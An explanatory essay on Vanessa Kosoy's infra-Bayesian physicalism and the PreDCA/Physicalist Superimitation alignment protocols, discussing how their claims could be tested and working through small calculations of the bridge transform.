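# Testing infra-Bayesian physicalism and PreDCA-style alignment protocols

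## What the theory and the protocols say

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that reason about a universe they are part of. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021. PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) and its successor, Physicalist Superimitation, are alignment protocols that Kosoy built on the theory. They are proposals for how a very capable AI could find the person it ought to serve, work out what that person wants, and act on it. The theory and the protocols are both part of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

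The fullest description of the programme is Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She argues that experiments alone can't make anyone confident about how results will carry over to new scales, architectures and algorithms. She says a proof about a mathematical model of an AI would still leave doubt about the model's assumptions, but people could examine those assumptions. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user who picks a birthday as a password.

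### The standard ideal agent

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI holds Bayesian beliefs. It assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicted each new observation. Before the first observation, simpler hypotheses have higher probabilities. A hypothesis is simpler if it has lower description complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Each extra bit halves the starting probability, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the probability of a 10-bit one. AIXI then picks the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions and observations.

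No computer could run AIXI, because it weighs every possible program, including those that never halt. Kosoy still finds it useful as a toy model, and much of her agenda lists its faults. Some of these matter mainly for the protocols. AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, whereas a person can care about the number of malaria cases in a country they will never visit. AIXI also describes a perfect agent, so it gives no way to tell whether an imperfect system, such as a human, is an agent and what its goals are. Infra-Bayesian physicalism grew out of two other faults. The true world is not among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent is not part of the world it reasons about.

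### A world that no hypothesis describes

An agent with finite hardware can consider only hypotheses that it has enough computing power to evaluate. The world contains the agent and much else, so none of these hypotheses describes it completely. Learning theorists call this situation nonrealizable. The problem becomes acute when agents model one another, because if Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem and similar problems, where a predictor simulates the agent to predict its choice and arranges the environment accordingly. The agent cannot also simulate the predictor. Kosoy claimed on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, that infra-Bayesianism solves a very large class of these problems in a fully formal way.

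A missing hypothesis can keep a Bayesian agent from learning even the patterns that its other hypotheses capture. Filan and Kosoy discussed a small example in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode from April 2022. An agent sees one bit a day. One of its hypotheses captures the pattern on even days, but none captures what happens on odd days. A Bayesian agent may fail to learn the even-day pattern because the update scores each hypothesis as a whole, including its predictions for the odd days.

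For example, suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.6 on even days and 1/3 on odd days, and the agent has two hypotheses. The first correctly assigns 0.6 to even days but assigns 0.5 to odd days. The second assigns 0.5 to even days and 0.4 to odd days, so it is wrong about both but closer than the first on odd days. Over a thousand pairs of days, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by about 39 bits on average, or odds of roughly 500 billion to one, and the agent becomes certain of a false probability for even days. If both hypotheses made the same mistake about odd days, the mistakes would cancel and the agent would favour the first hypothesis. The problem arises only when hypotheses err by different amounts, but any rich collection of hypotheses will contain some that do.

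An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd days unspecified. A belief in this theory is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Statisticians and economists who study imprecise probability were already using such sets, which they call credal sets. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, notes that the full theory uses a somewhat more general object, the infradistribution. The convex set expresses Knightian uncertainty, to which the agent assigns no single probability. The agent chooses an action by considering the worst case in the set.

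Suppose the chance of rain lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and rain costs 10. The expected loss is ten times the chance of rain, so it lies between 3 and 7, and the worst-case loss is 7. Now let an umbrella cost 6 and keep off all the rain. Carrying it loses 6 whatever the weather, which beats 7, so the infra-Bayesian agent carries it. A Bayesian who settles on the midpoint, a chance of 0.5, expects to lose 5 without the umbrella and leaves it at home. (Kosoy often states the rule for utilities instead of losses, in which case the agent maximises the minimum.)

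Filan asked what would be lost by averaging over the set, as that Bayesian does. Kosoy answered that averaging leads back to the Bayesian setting, where an agent has guarantees only for environments that match something in its prior. With the worst-case rule, the true environment only has to lie somewhere in the set. If the real chance of rain is 0.7, the figure of 7 is still an upper limit on the expected loss, but the figure of 5 is not. How useful the guarantee is depends on the set. An agent that allows any chance of rain from 0 to 1 gets a worst case of 10, which is correct but uninformative.

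Kosoy and Appel also needed a rule for updating such beliefs, so that an agent that acts repeatedly and plans how to respond to new information will still want to follow that plan when the information arrives. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule, as Kosoy acknowledges. She and Appel added a different mathematical language for it and connected it to reinforcement learning, in particular to regret bounds, which are proven limits on how much a learning algorithm loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. It is still debatable whether the worst case is the right thing to look at. In a later review comment on her status article, Kosoy mentioned a conjecture that would derive the rule from axioms, and wrote that a proof would do much to settle such worries.

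### An agent inside the world

AIXI has a fixed boundary between itself and its environment. Actions go out, observations come in, and every hypothesis is about how those two streams relate. Kosoy calls this cartesian privilege, and objects that scientists do not judge simplicity this way. When physicists call a theory simple, they mean that its equations for particles or fields are simple. Nobody has a simple equation for the colour values that will fall on one person's retina. To predict what its camera will show, an AIXI-like agent needs both the laws of physics and "bridge rules" that translate between fields and pixels, and these rules are enormously complicated.

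On AXRP, Kosoy used a thought experiment to argue that this is more than a one-time penalty. Someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds as long as some pixel is lit, and that a constant of nature changes once they are all dark. A scientist would dismiss this, since the laws of physics don't depend on a particular camera. But for the cartesian agent, "all pixels are black" is a very short description. If the strange hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than ordinary physics, it starts with about a millionth of the weight, and nothing the agent sees before the first towel can lower that ratio. That is far too much weight for the idea that a towel can alter physics. Kosoy's other example is evolution, which explains why we exist and which people use to reason about much else. An agent whose hypotheses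 cover only its own actions and observations can't even state a theory about what came before it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was an associate, named the problem of designing agents that don't assume a boundary between themselves and their environment "naturalized induction". Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had made an earlier attempt at it in a paper on agents embedded in space and time, but Kosoy thought that their approach had problems and that few people had followed it up.

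Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the boundary between the agent and its environment. Its hypotheses describe the universe from what Kosoy calls a bird's-eye view. Each one is a joint belief about the states the physical world could be in and the outputs programs could have. It includes programs because an agent with limited computing power can be unsure about the result of a long calculation. The bridge transform, the central operation of the theory, uses this joint belief to derive a belief about which computations the universe runs. The agent knows its own source code, so it can search each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, the agent does not exist in that universe and can more or less ignore it.

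The theory also bases an agent's utility on which computations the universe runs, wherever and in whatever material, rather than on the agent's own observations. Different agents can therefore have preferences about the same things, which a protocol needs if an AI is to adopt a human's goals. The original version required the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy herself called a "bizarre constraint" and under which an agent's loss can never rise because more computations are run.

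Kosoy told Filan that physicalism mostly provides something like a better prior, and that the study of agents who can read one another's source code could probably begin without it. Gergely Szűcs, who applied the framework to physics in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, called it "still somewhat tentative".

### PreDCA

If an AI can tell which programs its universe runs, it can, in principle, search those programs for people. PreDCA, which Kosoy presented in 2022, uses this idea to have the AI identify its user.

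In the detection stage, the AI looks for precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. The person who switched it on is a precursor. A cat that could have chewed through the power cable may be one too, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth in time to stop it. The classification stage has to pick out the user from among these precursors. Kosoy suggested several filters, such as requiring a very close causal connection between the user's actions and what the AI observes, or using a rough model from cognitive science to exclude non-humans. In the assistance stage, the AI infers the user's utility function and chooses the policy that serves it best. Detection and inference both rely on an agency measure, which expresses in bits how well a policy pursues some goal compared with policies drawn from a baseline distribution.

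In PreDCA, the AI infers the user's goals from its model of the world instead of from rewards or ratings sent by the user, so there is no feedback channel for it to seize. It infers the goals the user had before the AI began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want later. Both advantages depend on the inference being correct. An AI that picked the wrong agent, or misread the right one, would pursue the wrong goals with no feedback from the user to correct it.

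### Physicalist Superimitation

The 2023 version describes the same plan as "superimitation", which means taking the policy of one agent, the original, and producing behaviour that pursues the same goals significantly better. Most work on inferring goals from behaviour aims only to do as well as the original or to be less noisy, so Kosoy needs some source of advantage for the imitator. She considers giving it extra sensors and actions but finds this somewhat disappointing. She prefers to give it more computing power, so that it can run calculations faster than the original or run some that the original could not.

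Her way of identifying the user is also more specific. If the AI is first switched on in a room with one person, who can read everything it prints on a terminal while it watches that person through a camera, then each affects the other quickly and directly. No other agent is in such a tight causal loop with the AI early in its history. As Kosoy warns, this assumes that the room holds no other agent and that the threshold for counting something as an agent is set correctly.

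*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* puts the pieces together in a short list of steps. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI should:

1. identify all agents;
2. identify the user among them;
3. discard the hypothesis if it has no user or more than one;
4. infer the user's utility function.

It should then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, counting in each hypothesis the utility of that hypothesis's own user. Written as a formula, with the sum running over the hypotheses that survive, the AI maximises

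Σ P(h) × (expected utility, for the user in h, of following the policy if h is true).

Suppose an AI has three hypotheses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and drops the third because it contains no user. One policy would give the user in the first hypothesis a utility of 6 and the user in the second a utility of 0. Another would give them 4 and 5. The policies score 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 3 and 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5, so the AI follows the second. The two users may also be the same person as described by two theories, one of which is wrong about what that person wants.

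The example also leaves open how to scale the users' utilities relative to each other. A utility function has no natural unit, so the sum makes sense only once somebody has fixed a common scale. Doubling all the first user's numbers leaves that user's preferences unchanged, but the scores become 6 and 5.5 and the other policy wins.

Kosoy has a different reservation, which is that adding up utilities this way leaves no room for acausal trade, meaning deals between agents who cannot communicate but can reason about one another. She offers two optional steps to fix this. The AI would infer each possible user's prior as well as their utility function, then carry out Nash bargaining among all the possible users. The policy from the basic version would be the disagreement point, the outcome that holds if they strike no bargain. Nash bargaining picks the option with the largest product of everyone's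 gains over that point. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every option's product, so the problem of units disappears at this stage, although it remains in the policy used as the disagreement point.

Kosoy is explicit that all of this specifies what the AI should optimise and is not an algorithm. Nobody could carry out the steps literally, because there are far too many hypotheses and each may describe an entire universe. She hopes that a feasible learning algorithm can approximate the result, much as known algorithms come close to ideal Bayesian behaviour in certain small environments without tracking every hypothesis. In 2023 she wrote that the details of such an algorithm were unknown, and she classed the protocol itself as an informal model, inspired by mathematics but not yet rigorous. Anyone who wants to run Physicalist Superimitation therefore has to supply the algorithm, and when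 the resulting program misbehaves, the fault may lie in that algorithm and not in the specification. Kosoy also left the extension from one user to a group "as an exercise to the reader".

### Dates and names

Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She was already explaining infra-Bayesianism on AXRP in March 2021, some months before she and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism. PreDCA followed in 2022, and she renamed it Physicalist Superimitation in the 2023 status article. In undated notes added to that article since then, she calls the theory Formal Computational Realism and the protocol Computational Superimitation, or COSI.

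The most important change since 2023 concerns the monotonicity principle. In her review comment, Kosoy called it by far the biggest issue with the framework, and consequently with the protocol, and pointed to a proposed solution. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) then introduced definitions that don't require monotonicity. Calculations that use the 2021 definitions therefore apply to an older version of the theory.

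Much of the other new work is in learning theory. Kosoy's list of her later posts includes her master's thesis, which analyses regret for an infra-Bayesian version of a standard repeated-choice problem, and a paper with Appel as first author on regret bounds for decision-makers whose models are convex sets of distributions. This work strengthens the theory behind physicalism but does not supply an algorithm for the protocol. The agenda does not depend on the protocol succeeding. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal for her research group CORAL, describes Physicalist Superimitation as "one candidate approach" to a protocol that researchers could prove effective under stated assumptions.

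## Deciding what would count as a test

Nobody can test Physicalist Superimitation by running it, because there is no algorithm for it. This follows from Kosoy's approach, which the explanatory essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls "desiderata-first", as opposed to the more common "algorithms-first". Algorithms-first researchers take a kind of AI that people might build and look for ways to make it safe. Kosoy starts with precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them.

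Criteria can be wrong too. People can check them in four ways: by proving theorems or finding counterexamples, calculating what happens in a very small model, comparing the theory's consequences with something they already know, or running a program and measuring its behaviour. Each method catches different mistakes, so a claim that somebody "tested" these designs means little unless we know which methods they used.

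### Proofs and counterexamples

A proof shows that a conclusion holds in every case that meets the stated assumptions. One counterexample, a case that meets the assumptions but in which the conclusion is false, is enough to show that the conclusion does not always follow from them.

The simpler of Kosoy's two counterexamples about regret bounds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* involves a trap, an action that the agent can't undo. In one environment, action A leads to a good outcome forever and action B to a bad one. In another, the outcomes are swapped. The agent's first action fixes the outcome before it has learned which environment it is in, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in both.

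Her other example, which has no traps, rules out a regret bound that grows only modestly with the environment's description complexity and its diameter. The diameter is roughly the time an agent that knew the environment would need to travel between its most distant states. In the example, an agent types a password of n bits, one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one takes it to the only state that gives a reward, where it can stay. The description complexity and the diameter are both small, since they grow in proportion to n, but the agent has to guess the password. With 20 bits there are about a million possible passwords, and finding the right one takes about half a million attempts on average. With 40 bits, the description complexity and the diameter roughly double, while the average number of attempts rises to about 550 billion.

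Kosoy attributed both problems to the way learning theorists usually define a guarantee, not to a fault in the agent. A counterexample means that something in the claim has to change, but there is often a choice between changing the algorithm, the assumptions or the definition of success.

A proof can't establish that a real machine and its user meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, even if somebody proved that Physicalist Superimitation always identifies the right user when no other agent is in the room, the AI could still serve the wrong person if a colleague were there too.

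### Small finite models

A finite model has few enough possible states, programs and policies that someone can work everything out exactly. The earlier calculation with three hypotheses, in which doubling one user's utilities changed the AI's choice, was a check of this kind. It took only arithmetic, and it exposed a gap in the specification.

Newcomb's problem provides another. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor, Omega, foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise it holds nothing. The agent can take the second box or both. Kosoy said in Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023) that infra-Bayesianism leads to optimal behaviour in such cases.

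Suppose the agent knows only that the second box is either full or empty, and applies the worst-case rule. The second box alone guarantees nothing and the pair guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes both. If the agent instead has a hypothesis that rules out every outcome in which Omega predicted wrongly, taking the second box alone yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the second box. Kosoy's claim holds in this case, but the worst-case rule produces the good result only when the hypothesis connects the prediction with the choice.

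Small calculations are good for catching definitions that give absurd answers, and a small model can serve as a counterexample to a general claim. But a good result in a small model doesn't establish that larger models will behave the same way. The small model may also leave out the hard part of the problem. The example above starts with the right hypothesis written in by hand, whereas a real agent would have to learn it.

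### Comparisons with what people already know

A comparison checks a consequence of the theory against physics, human values or existing agents. On AXRP, Kosoy discussed the example of a towel over a camera, which compares an AIXI-like agent unfavorably with a scientist. The monotonicity principle can be compared with human values, since most people would object to a universe running additional computations if those computations were minds in pain. Kosoy told Petillo that Szűcs's work on quantum mechanics was "kind of a test case" for whether her framework can clear up philosophical confusion.

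A mismatch counts against the claim that a definition captures what people mean by "agent" or "user". However, a theorist can often blame the evidence about people instead of the definition. Behavioural economists have reported many inconsistencies in people's choices, and some readers conclude that humans have no utility function. Kosoy finds this "deeply unconvincing". She suspects that much of the research doesn't replicate, and notes that people who learn about an irrational habit tend to behave differently afterwards. She would rather attribute such lapses to limited computing power or information, to errors that vanish in the relevant limit, or to noise.

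She may be right, but if a theory of human goals can attribute every awkward choice to noise, no human choice can count against it. A tester has to decide in advance how much noise to allow and which choices would be too systematic to count as noise.

A theory's match with a result is weaker evidence when the theorist already knew the result. Physicists developed quantum mechanics long before infra-Bayesian physicalism existed, so a good fit would show that the newer theory can accommodate known physics. A correct prediction of a result that nobody had yet looked up or measured would be stronger evidence.

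### Running programs

A running program can surprise the person who wrote it. A modest example appears in the comments under Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about the wider field of mathematical research on what agents are. One commenter had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data from the universal distribution, the simplicity-weighted distribution over programs that AIXI uses as its starting beliefs. The commenter reported that they apparently do, but called the connection with the theory very loose. The prediction had the merit that it could have failed, but its success doesn't favour Kosoy's theory over any other in which simplicity matters.

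To test a protocol, researchers could simulate a world that contains a user, write the user's utility function, and check whether a program implementing the protocol recovers it. They would then know the right answer, which nobody does for a human. If the world is small enough for the program to follow the specification exactly, a failure must come from the specification or a coding error, not from a poor algorithm. A success would show only that this program works in that world with that amount of computing power.

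Kosoy suggests that small programs could still guide the design of large ones. Engineers designed deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, by analogy with Q-learning, a simple method for learning which actions lead to reward that theorists understand well. She told Petillo that researchers might likewise find toy algorithms with rigorous arguments for their alignment, then build practical systems that resemble them. The rigorous arguments would not carry over to the practical systems.

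The effort a test takes also matters. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* (March 2026), an essay on research method, recommends doing the easiest checks first. It starts with thought experiments, which take almost no effort and eliminate a surprising number of bad ideas, followed by real-world examples, then simulations, then building something. This ordering leaves out proofs, although Kosoy relies on them most. A proof can take years, so it makes sense to first check whether the claim fails on a few small models.

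### Which checks suit which claims

The table lists the designs' six main claims and the checks that a tester could attempt for each, whether or not anyone has done so.

| Claim | Proof or counterexample | Small finite model | Comparison | Running program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge transform finds the computations that a universe runs | Yes | Yes, with a few states and programs | Yes: quantum mechanics, or ordinary judgements about what a computer is running | Only to do the finite calculation |
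| The agency measure picks out the agents | Yes | Yes, with a short list of policies | Yes: people, animals, thermostats | Yes: programs of known design |
| Causal role picks out the user | Yes, given assumptions about who is nearby | Yes | Yes: whom an onlooker would call the user | Yes: simulated worlds with a known user |
| The AI can infer what the user wants | Yes | Yes | In part: nobody can look up a person's utility function | Yes: simulated users with known goals |
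| The AI's beliefs can be trusted | Yes | In part: a few hypotheses, one of them misleading | In part: hypotheses that scientists would dismiss | In part: small learners only |
| The AI learns fast enough | Yes: regret bounds | In part: exact losses, but not how they grow | In part: how much data people need | Yes: measured learning curves |

The protocol identifies computations, then agents, then the user, then the user's goals, using each answer to find the next. A tester can still examine one step alone by supplying the correct answer to the previous step. For example, a tester could give a program a list of the agents in a simulated room and have it identify only the user. If the program fails even with a correct list, the tester has found a problem with that step without needing a better agency measure.

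The whole chain can be unreliable even if each step passes its own test. If each of the four steps gave the right answer 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81% of the time. In practice, the errors may well be related, because a bridge transform that misses part of a person's thinking could also make that person look like a weaker agent with different goals.

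### Why Kosoy puts theory first

Kosoy distrusts extrapolation without theory largely because a trend in today's systems may break abruptly beyond the range researchers have measured, and without a theory they would have no warning. She told Petillo that purely empirical models let researchers see one step ahead but not the cliff three steps ahead. Normally people could fall off, learn from it and correct the model, but she thinks this is no longer acceptable once a failure could be a global catastrophe.

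Petillo raised climate change, where people can point to small disasters and rising temperatures before the worst has happened. Kosoy replied that climate scientists also have physics. They are unsure how much warming to expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but they know why carbon dioxide warms the planet. In her view, people who study AI have only correlations, and others can always dispute what causes them.

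She also thinks that theorists need less data here than in physics. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so people can study them without observing them first. Theorists do need to know which properties of the real world to assume, but she finds it plausible that physics and other sciences already supply enough information.

Deep learning, which Kosoy herself discusses, is an awkward case for that last claim. Theorists have proved that learning from arbitrary data can be infeasible for a neural network even when the network could represent the right answer perfectly. Yet neural networks succeed on many kinds of real problems. Kosoy infers that the world has some general property, perhaps related to how it divides into parts, that makes it learnable, but nobody can yet describe this property mathematically. People had to run programs to see that the theorems, though correct, cover kinds of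 data the world rarely produces.

Kosoy's comparison with cryptography also sets a demanding standard. Where proofs are missing, she would accept strongly supported conjectures, as cryptographers do, but cryptographers trust theirs in large part because many people have spent years trying to break them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists only three names under the learning-theoretic agenda, and Kosoy says the main bottleneck is too few theorists. A conjecture that few people have tried to break deserves less trust than one that has survived decades of attempts, even if the two look similar.

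Proofs can't settle whether the definitions are the right ones. Kosoy has a different standard for that, which she sets out when defending expected utility. She thinks researchers should begin with plausible assumptions and try to build a theory. The theory's richness, good fit with other knowledge, explanatory power and practical usefulness would each be evidence that it is on the right track. She thinks a productive objection would offer a demonstrably better alternative, or a good argument that the theory can't handle some very concrete problem.

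Expected utility does well by this standard, since control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning all use it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a much shorter record. It has links to learning theory and physics, but its practical usefulness for alignment is still unproven. Usefulness is also the hardest of the four to achieve by accident, because a mathematical theory can be rich and well connected without describing anything in the world.

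Kosoy still sees a role for experiments. She told Petillo that theorists should ideally suggest experiments, and that experimenters should find new phenomena for theorists to explain. She already had questions she wanted experiments to address. She also planned to create an experimental group that would work closely with her, but hadn't got around to it.

### Too little correction?

Altair defends doing research in this field without experiments. In *Agent foundations* he writes that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, that creating them in order to study them would be too dangerous, and that existing models don't display the phenomenon he is studying. He thinks he lacks understanding rather than data. His precedent is the theory of computation, where people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

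Several commenters disagreed. One argued that mathematical elegance is a poor guide, because people remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. The same commenter noted that humans are at least occasionally agents and that today's AI models are somewhat agentic and cheap to experiment on, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first very powerful AI if it doesn't help us understand either. Another commenter compared the field to string theory and complained that its researchers use real agents mainly as targets to overfit their models to.

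Someone else defended armchair work by listing ideas that came from it, including Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines. The first critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them rigorously by experiment and discarded many others.

Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world. Once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for concrete ways to apply it, but after more than three years he did not yet have such a theory.

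Kosoy can't rely on that defence as much, because she and Appel have published definitions. For a small universe, the bridge transform should give a definite answer about which programs the universe runs, and people can calculate that answer and argue about it. The point about existing agents also applies directly to her, because PreDCA is supposed to recognise humans, and perhaps cats, as agents, so they are fair test cases now.

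Her programme has already been corrected in places without experiments. The password game ruled out an attractive form of regret bound, and dissatisfaction with the monotonicity principle led to new definitions. Mathematicians are well placed to notice such errors. They are less likely to notice when a consistent and elegant definition is wrong about people, and to detect that they need to compare it with real agents or measure running programs.

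A theoretical programme can also have a practical benchmark. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to predict the outputs of neural networks by reasoning about their structure. According to Arb Research, ARC's current goal is to make predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from running the network on samples. ARC reports that working on concrete technical problems gave it a clearer view of the big picture, which led to further technical progress. Kosoy's benchmarks are mathematical. She wants a prior that a learning algorithm can use in feasible time, and suggests a precise meaning for "feasible". She also wants the prior to be rich enough for sophisticated models of the real world, but she offers no comparable measure of richness.

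Cole Wyeth raised doubts about the agenda itself in *abramdemski's Shortform*, researcher Abram Demski's page of short notes, begun in 2020. Demski had suggested taking existing demonstrations of unsafe AI and building an alternative that does better on several of the same measures without gaming them. He suggested this might be done by scaling up infra-Bayesianism, which he described as an existing theory in need of a "totally groundbreaking implementation".

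Wyeth expected that any version able to compete with modern language models would be a partly justified change to how developers train them or deploy them as agents, meant to make them generalise more cautiously. Few of the theorems would then carry over, and perhaps only a general pessimism about uncertainty would remain. He said this wasn't really a criticism of infra-Bayesianism, but it means that a cautious language model could pass Demski's test without providing much evidence for the theory that inspired it.

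Kosoy answered that she doesn't usually see a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess is Physicalist Superimitation, and she thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches are promising. Wyeth agreed that alignment requires a more rigorous theory, but doubted that anyone could complete one soon. Kosoy explained that by "complete" she meant that the theory would exist and engineers could use it, as with information theory, and that "create" would have been a better word.

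She declined to speculate in public about heuristic implementations of infra-Bayesianism because she thought sharing such ideas could be dangerous. Wyeth accepted this but replied that the conversation then couldn't make meaningful progress. Her refusal also limits what outsiders can judge. They can check her published definitions and proofs and write their own programs, but they have no reason to give the theory credit for experiments they can't inspect.

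## Calculating which programs a small universe runs

The bridge transform is the easiest part of the theory for an outsider to check. Kosoy and Appel defined it for any finite universe. The smallest useful one has two physical states and one program with two possible outputs, and a reader can calculate its bridge transform by hand.

### Outputs, states and joint beliefs

The calculation starts with a finite list of programs and the outputs they might produce. A computational universe assigns one output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. One program that outputs 0 or 1 gives two computational universes, and three such programs give eight. Only one assignment is correct, but an agent that hasn't worked out the outputs can't tell which.

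Some programs never halt, so they have no output. When Filan raised this with Kosoy on AXRP, she answered that the theory can assign them an output anyway, because nobody will ever have evidence for or against it. The agent stays uncertain about what that output is.

Φ is the set of physical states, where a state can be a complete history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis may describe atoms and another tennis balls.

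A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, expressed as a set of contributions. A contribution gives a non-negative weight to each pair (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state, and the weights add up to at most 1. The set must be convex and include its limit points. If it includes a contribution, it must also include every contribution obtained by lowering its weights. At least one member must have weights that add up to exactly 1, which makes it an ordinary probability distribution. Totals below 1 are allowed because one step of the bridge transform deletes weight.

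A hypothesis is informative about computation only if it links outputs to states. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, a computer is about to display the result of a program. The agent doesn't know the result or which number will appear on the screen, but it knows the two will match.

### The two conditions

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, the set α of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. A program is realised if it has the same output in every member of α.

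*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every member of α gives 63, then the universe has computed 7 × 9 somewhere. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on which is right, so nobody can have entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, done it in their head, or even arranged 63 items in a 7-by-9 grid. A computation is realised if its result makes a physical difference, whether or not any machine followed the steps of a particular program. The grid therefore counts, though many people would hesitate to call it a computation.

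Some sets don't divide programs neatly into realised and unrealised. Suppose two programs each output 0 or 1, and a lamp is on exactly when their outputs are equal. If the lamp is on, α contains two computational universes, one where both outputs are 0 and one where both are 1. The physical facts determine that the outputs are equal, but not what either output is. Kosoy and Appel call such programs entangled.

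The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), contains every contribution θ on triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight to a triple only if y is in α.
2. Take any function s that replaces each computational universe with another or leaves it alone. Change y to s(y) in every triple, delete the weight of any triple whose new y is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

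In symbols, for every s the contribution

θₛ(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), summed over the triples with s(y) = y′ and y′ in α,

must belong to Θ.

The first condition means that the physical facts can't rule out the correct outputs. The second means that if the physical facts leave two outputs open, the agent should be able to swap one for the other without contradicting its own joint belief. Kosoy and Appel offer much the same reading but say it didn't lead them to the definition. They justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties, which is a good reason for other people to try it on examples.

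*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*, the first appendix to the theory, restates the substitution test as a set of inequalities. After any substitution, the expected value of any function with values between 0 and 1 must not exceed the highest expected value Θ allows. The appendix also proves that the transform always exists and that ignoring α gives back the original Θ, which a tester can use to catch arithmetic mistakes. A computer can check every substitution in a small case, but the number of substitutions grows quickly, from 4 for one two-output program to 256 for two.

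### One program and two states

Suppose the program outputs either 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, physics gives state A with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1. If it outputs 1, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The set α contains the outputs that the physical facts leave open. The program is unrealised when α is {0, 1} and realised when α is {0} or {1}.

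If the output is 0 and all the weight is labelled as unrealised, state A has weight 0.9 and state B has weight 0.1, both with α = {0, 1}. Substituting output 1 for output 0 keeps all the weight, because 1 is in α, and so puts weight 0.9 on output 1 with state A. But Θ allows that pair a weight of at most 0.3, so the labelling fails.

At most 0.3 of the weight on state A can therefore be unrealised. The other 0.6 must have α = {0}, and the substitution deletes it because 1 is not in {0}. All of the 0.1 on state B can be unrealised, since Θ allows up to 0.7 for output 1 with state B. The total unrealised weight is at most 0.4. The table shows the same total when starting from output 1.

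| Output | State | Probability | Most that can be unrealised | Remainder, which must be realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

For one program with two outputs, the shortcut is to add up the smaller of the two probabilities at each state. This sum, the overlap, equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions. Here the distance is ½(|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6, so the limit is 0.4. Kosoy and Appel proved the general rule in their Proposition 2.6.

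If both outputs lead to the same distribution over states, the distance is 0 and the program can be unrealised with probability 1. If they lead to distributions with no state in common, the distance is 1 and the program is certainly realised.

An agent locates itself in a universe by the same method. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, an agent's code takes the sight of a red room as input and outputs which hand to lift. If the physical world would differ depending on the code's output, the universe is running the code on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room. If lifting the left hand gave the distribution for output 0 above, and lifting the right hand gave the one for output 1, the agent would see a red room with probability at least 0.6.

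### Programs whose outputs the agent already knows

If the agent is instead certain that the output is 0, Θ gives no weight to output 1. If any weight had α = {0, 1}, substituting 1 for 0 would produce a pair that Θ rules out, so the program must be realised. This is true even if both outputs would have led to identical physics. An agent certain of every output would have to count every program as running.

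Replacing certainty with ordinary probabilities doesn't help much. Suppose the two outputs again lead to identical physics, and the agent assigns each a probability of exactly ½. If a contribution's weights total 1, each output already has its full ½. If any of the weight on output 1 is labelled unrealised, substituting 0 moves it to output 0, which then exceeds ½. The same applies in the other direction, so the contribution must label the program as realised. Some contributions with a smaller total still pass with the program labelled unrealised, such as one with ½ on output 0 and nothing on output 1. According to Kosoy, more or less every program is always running for a Bayesian agent. Under complete Knightian uncertainty, either output may have any probability up to 1, so the substitution can move weight between them without exceeding a limit.

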